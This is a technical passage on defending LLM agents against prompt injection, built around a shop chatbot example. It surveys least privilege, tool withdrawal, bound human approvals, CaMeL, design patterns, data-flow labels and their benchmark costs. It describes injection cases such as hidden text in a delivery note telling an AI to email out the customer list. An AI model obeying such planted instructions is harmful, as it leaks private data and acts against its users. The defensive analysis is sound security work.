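The mildest restriction is to replace a general tool with one that does a single job. A refund tool that accepts any card and any amount would let the model pay a stranger £500. This version accepts only an item and the number of broken pieces:

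```python
def refund_broken(item_id, broken):
    item = find_item(item_id, owner=session.customer_id)
    if broken < 1 or item.refunded + broken > item.quantity:
        raise ValueError("not a possible number of items")
    total = (item.refunded + broken) * item.refund_each
    if total > 50:
        return ask_staff(item, broken)
    return pay(item, broken * item.refund_each)
```

The shop's own records supply the card details and the refund amount, £13.70 per mug, and the pay function records every refund. The £50 limit applies to the running total, so the model can't get around it by splitting a £54.80 refund into two payments of £27.40. But if one mug is broken and the model reports three, the tool pays £41.10, because three is a possible number.

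The shop could fix the email's wording as well as its recipient, so that send_email sends only a standard confirmation. Similarly, for coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend replacing the common "find" command, which can run code on the files it finds, with a purpose-built search tool that can't run code.

The drawback is that a programmer has to anticipate each job. A customer who wants the confirmation sent to a work address would need a new tool or a member of staff.

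### Access tied to the person asking

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that an agent's permissions never exceed its user's, and that developers then reduce them further.

For a customer, the shop's login system can issue a temporary token that limits every lookup to that customer's records. The system never passes the token to the model. The limit applies even if a programmer forgot the ownership check in look_up_order.

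Limiting an assistant's access to what its user already has reduces its usefulness very little. In one of their case studies, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect no loss from limiting an appointment-booking assistant's calendar access in this way. The assistant remains vulnerable to instructions in text from third parties. For example, a hotel's description could contain an instruction to book the most expensive suite, and the limit wouldn't prevent the booking because the user is allowed to make it.

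Giving the assistant the same access as its user also does little to limit it when the user is the shop's manager, who can open everything. The manager's assistant therefore needs its own account with fewer permissions.

### Withdrawing tools after the model reads outside text

According to David C., the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. In a simple version, the host program tracks whether any outside text has entered the context. Once it has, the program blocks every risky call for the rest of the session.

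Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used a proof checker to establish when this kind of design works. The proof needed a definition of security that a useful assistant could meet. A traditional definition requires that nothing an outsider receives depends on the user's private data. That would rule out an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times.

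Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent, which has the same plan and the same checks but a model that never obeys outside text. Call a pair of possible private values a leak if an attacker can write text that makes the agent's visible actions differ between them. The agent is relatively secure if

$$\text{Leaks}(\text{agent}) \subseteq \text{Leaks}(\text{reference})$$

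so that an injection reveals nothing the attacker couldn't have learned from the task itself.

The main theorem covers agents whose plan is fixed before they read outside text. Such an agent is relatively secure if, when it first reads outside text, the host program permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. This holds however easily the model is fooled, as long as each injection causes only one call and the points at which the model follows an injection are fixed in advance.

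An assistant that gives up its ability to send messages has to do so before it reads a stranger's email. If it waits until it has read both the email and a private record, an injection in the email can make it send the record out first. Giving up the ability after reading the email but before reading the record is still too late, because the assistant may hold private data from an earlier session.

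The theorem doesn't cover agents like the shop's, in which the model chooses each call as it goes. It also doesn't guarantee usefulness. As Dongol points out, a program that refuses every call is perfectly secure by this definition, and an assistant that loses its sending tool can't reply to the email it has just read. The shop could reduce this problem by withdrawing only the general send_email tool and keeping the one that sends standard confirmations, since an injection could do little with the confirmation tool.

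### Human approval

A person can approve actions that no rule could safely allow in advance, but the approval has to apply to one exact action. In one of Dongol's examples, a user, Alice, approves a reply to an email, and the host program records only that the agent may send one message. An injection then makes the agent use that permission to send Alice's private data, and the program blocks the real reply because the permission has already been used.

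Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, tie each approval to a single request. Their software writes out the action, the recipient, the user, the session and the other details in a fixed order and computes

$$h = \text{HMAC}(k, \text{request}),$$

a short code that depends on every character of the request and on a secret key $k$. The agent has neither the key nor direct access to the email service. A separate program recomputes $h$ just before sending, and it refuses if anything has changed, if the approval is old or if someone has already used it.

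It is much less clear how reliably people review such requests. Willison describes "user fatigue", in which people who are asked constantly start saying yes to everything, and mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack when tired from jet lag. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research finding that people didn't read notices that annoyed them and that non-experts relied too heavily on a computer's advice. Even a careful reviewer can miss data hidden in an email as invisible characters.

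These are reasons for doubt, but they don't provide an error rate. The experiments in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) assume that a person would stop every harmful call. The results therefore show how many questions people would have to answer under each design, but not how well they would answer them.

Asking users for approval less often should help them pay attention. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks for an assistant. The user could approve ten separate actions, or read the email once and vouch for it, after which the assistant does all ten. Vouching for the email avoids nine interruptions, but if the user overlooks a hidden instruction in it, there is no second chance to catch it.

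### How CaMeL handles one request

In April 2023, Willison proposed splitting an assistant between two models. The privileged model has tools but never reads outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a fixed program and labels on the data.

Suppose the shop's manager types, "Send last week's breakage report to the supplier. The address is in the latest delivery note." Someone has added hidden text to the note that gives a stranger's address as the supplier's and instructs any AI to email out the customer list.

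1. The privileged model receives the manager's request and the tool descriptions, but not the note. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```python
report = get_breakage_report("last week")
note = get_latest_delivery_note()
address = ask_reader("Find the supplier's email address", note, EmailAddress)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Breakages", body=report)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The report comes from the shop's database, and staff and registered suppliers may read it. The note comes from outside.

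3. The ask_reader line passes the note to the quarantined model, which must return an email address and nothing else. The hidden text fools it, and it returns the stranger's address. The interpreter stores this in the variable "address" and labels it as derived from the note. The privileged model never sees it.

4. Before it runs send_email, the interpreter runs the shop's policy, a short function that inspects the call and its labels. The policy requires the recipient to come from the manager's own request or to match the list of registered suppliers. The stranger's address does neither, so the interpreter refuses the call or asks the manager.

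The instruction to email the customer list fails for a simpler reason. The quarantined model can't call tools, and no line of the program fetches the list. If the note had been genuine, the address would have matched the supplier list, and the report would have gone out without any questions.

Willison's original design would have sent the report to the stranger because it protected the choice of actions but not the values passed to them. CaMeL's developers pointed out this flaw and added the labels to fix it.

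CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it wouldn't stop a customer from asking for order 48214. The shop would still need to limit lookups to the logged-in user's own orders.

### What CaMeL gains and costs

CaMeL's developers, quoted by Willison, say it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo security tests. But Kolluri and colleagues report that CaMeL and similar designs have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

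Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found the same trade-off when they tested ten defences on five models. CaMeL was the most effective overall but caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. This loss may grow when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports a substantial loss from protecting each agent separately and a further, generally smaller one from extending the protection to what the agents send one another.

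### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues organise designs like these into six patterns. The patterns share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions".

| Pattern | What it forbids | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model can't read the results of its actions; it only picks from a fixed list | A user's message can lead to the wrong choice from the list |
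| Plan, then execute | Tool results can't add or change steps | Change the content of a planned step, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A document can't affect how the system handles any other document | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual model | The model with tools can't read outside text | Corrupt a value that the other model extracts |
| Code, then execute | Outside text can't change the program | Corrupt the values that the program uses |
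| Context minimisation | The user's message can't affect how the model words the final answer | Affect the search or query that comes first |

CaMeL is an example of "code, then execute", with labels added to catch corrupted values.

Map-reduce would let the shop's chatbot keep using product reviews. A separate model without tools reads each review of a frying pan and answers a fixed question, such as whether food sticks, with "yes", "no" or "unclear". Ordinary code counts the answers, and the chatbot sees only the totals. A hostile review can then change only one answer, which its author could also do with an ordinary false review. The chatbot can no longer pass on an interesting detail from a review unless someone wrote a question about it.

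Context minimisation protects a chatbot from a customer who tries to talk it into a £500 refund. The model turns the customer's message into a search of the refund policy. The host program then removes the message from the context, and the model writes its answer using only the policy passage that the search found. The answer will be safe but may miss the point of an unusual question.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues see a weakness in screening a shop chatbot's messages by topic. The screening program accepts or rejects each message as a whole, so a customer might get an improper question through by putting it in the same message as a proper one.

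"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" recommends combining design patterns and building agents for particular applications. A chatbot that only handles orders and refunds needs few actions, so strict limits barely reduce its usefulness.

### Data-flow control in 2026

Data-flow control, also called information-flow control, applies the labelling idea more systematically. In a simple version, each value has a secrecy level $c$ and a trust level $i$. When software or a model combines two values, the result gets

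$$(c, i) = (\max(c_1, c_2),\ \min(i_1, i_2)),$$

so it is as secret as the more secret value and only as trustworthy as the less trustworthy one. A summary of a stranger's email is therefore still untrusted, however sensible it looks. Each tool has a maximum secrecy and a minimum trust for its inputs, and the software refuses any call outside those limits.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, measured what such labels add to a fixed plan. They ran AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano.

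| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 0.4% (4 of 949) | 53.0% |
| Fixed plan and label checks | 0.0% | 29.0% |

The labels stopped four attacks but lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points, mostly because the checks rejected plans that passed outside data to a sensitive tool. The test probably understates the labels' value, because AgentDojo's attacks mainly inject instructions, which a fixed plan already ignores. Girrens and Wang describe another kind of attack, in which an invoice contains the attacker's account number but no instruction, so a fixed plan to pay the invoice would pay the attacker.

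The system also saves results in memory. When a user returns the next day, the planning model sees a description of each saved result, such as "invoice from Acme", but not its contents. Each saved result keeps its labels. In tests that spanned several requests, the label checks again reduced the share of tasks completed, from 62.5% to 35.3%.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like these make data-flow control look worse than it is. Researchers often compare a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected agent that may do anything, but many real products ask the user before every action with consequences. Kolluri and colleagues consider it fairer to measure how much an agent can do without interrupting anyone, and they tested this on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini.

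| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Asks only when labels break a rule | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES, which also hides outside text from the planning model | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia, whose planning model also knows the rules | 59.1% | about 17 |

By this measure, labels make an agent more useful. Prudentia improved on FIDES without loosening any rule, because a model given the rules can often find a permitted way to do the job. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

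Prudentia did best on tasks that didn't depend on outside text. In a test on simulated websites, where users asked it to post a comment or vote for a post, it blocked every attack and needed no approvals. Attackers diverted the unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of cases.

### Rules checked before and during a run

CaMeL checks each call just before it runs, so it may discover a problem after most of the work is done. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole program before any tool runs. They translate it into a diagram of its possible steps, and an existing checking program searches every path for a violation. One of their rules is

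$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})),$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every step of every path" and "tainted" means derived from an untrusted source. Rules can also cover order, for example that a refund above £50 must come after an approval. If a plan breaks a rule, the software shows the planning model the offending path and asks for a better plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

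An agent without a fixed plan needs checks while it runs. Zhao and colleagues developed ClawGuard, which derives rules from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside, and the user confirms them. It then checks every call against lists of permitted and forbidden commands, files and websites, and asks the user about anything on neither list. With ClawGuard, the five models resisted every attack in the three tests with web pages and other tool results. Average resistance rose from 57% to 87% for skill files, and from 62% to 90% in one of the two tests of connectors, so about one attack in ten still succeeded in those tests.

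Some defences use a model to make part of the decision, which can bring back the original weakness. DRIFT limits an agent to actions that fit the user's request, but it uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with that request. When Ma and colleagues adapted their attacks, the success rate against DRIFT on GPT-4o mini rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. Rewording an attack shouldn't help against CaMeL or ROPE, which both track where data came from, if their policies are correct.

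Some defences reduce completed tasks less than CaMeL does. In the same study, ROPE and Progent, which restricts tool calls to a policy based on the user's request, each reduced them by at most seven percentage points. Some adapted attacks still succeeded, including 7.7% against Progent on GPT-4o mini. Ma and Schmid's SecureClaw reduced successful attacks on that model from 31.5% to 0.6%, while completed tasks fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. That comparison didn't include attacks adapted to SecureClaw, so the 0.6% may be optimistic.

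Databases can also enforce such rules. Summers and colleagues show how a database could accept a change in a user's status from "created" to "verified" and reject every other change. The shop could allow an order to go from "delivered" to "refunded" only once, so a second refund would fail no matter which program requested it.

### When the next step depends on outside text

Fixed plans suit requests that specify the action. If the manager asks an assistant to do everything in a supplier's email, nobody can write the plan without reading the email. Ma and colleagues found that such open-ended requests were also the most dangerous. Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, compared with 43% to 64% for more specific requests. Progent and DRIFT resisted these attacks partly by allowing only tools that read data.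 An assistant with those limits is safer, but it can't do any task in the email that requires changing something.

A plan can include branches, such as "if the note reports a shortage, email the supplier". But somebody has to foresee each branch, which gets harder as tasks get longer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem in an agent that queries a database. If the model can't read the results, it can't detect that its query missed something and run another.

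The user can vouch for the email, as in Kolluri and colleagues' example, or a developer can let the model read it and then remove the risky tools. Either option sacrifices some automation or some protection.

### Wrong policies and false facts

A check in code enforces its rule even when the rule is wrong. If the shop had limited each payment, rather than the total, to £50, the software would have approved both halves of the split refund. In the CaMeL example, the policy accepts any address on the list of registered suppliers. If suppliers can edit their own entries through a website, anyone who steals a supplier's password can add an address that passes the check.

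Even a security proof doesn't remove this problem. One of Dongol's example assistants sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. The assistant still counts as secure against an injection that asks for the calendar, because the attacker could have obtained it with an ordinary request. If the user didn't want strangers to have the calendar, the fault is in the plan, which the proof doesn't check.

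Someone also has to update the policies whenever a tool or supplier changes. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. The shop's programmers could write most of the rules for a support chatbot, but a personal assistant with dozens of connectors has no such team to write them.

False facts are even harder to guard against, because an action based on one can satisfy a correct policy and still be wrong. Suppose a registered supplier sends a genuine invoice for 60 mugs when only 50 arrived. The account number matches the shop's records, and the manager has asked the assistant to pay the invoice. The labels correctly show that the figure came from the supplier, but not whether it is correct. If the policy rejects every amount taken from an invoice, the assistant can't pay any invoices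 without help.

The model can also introduce the error itself, and Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that data-flow control doesn't prevent it from inventing a fact or misunderstanding a task. If the model reports three broken mugs instead of one, the refund tool pays £41.10, even though the customer, the order and the amount per mug are all correct. To catch such errors, the shop needs a second source of information, such as the warehouse's count of the delivery or a photograph of the broken mug.
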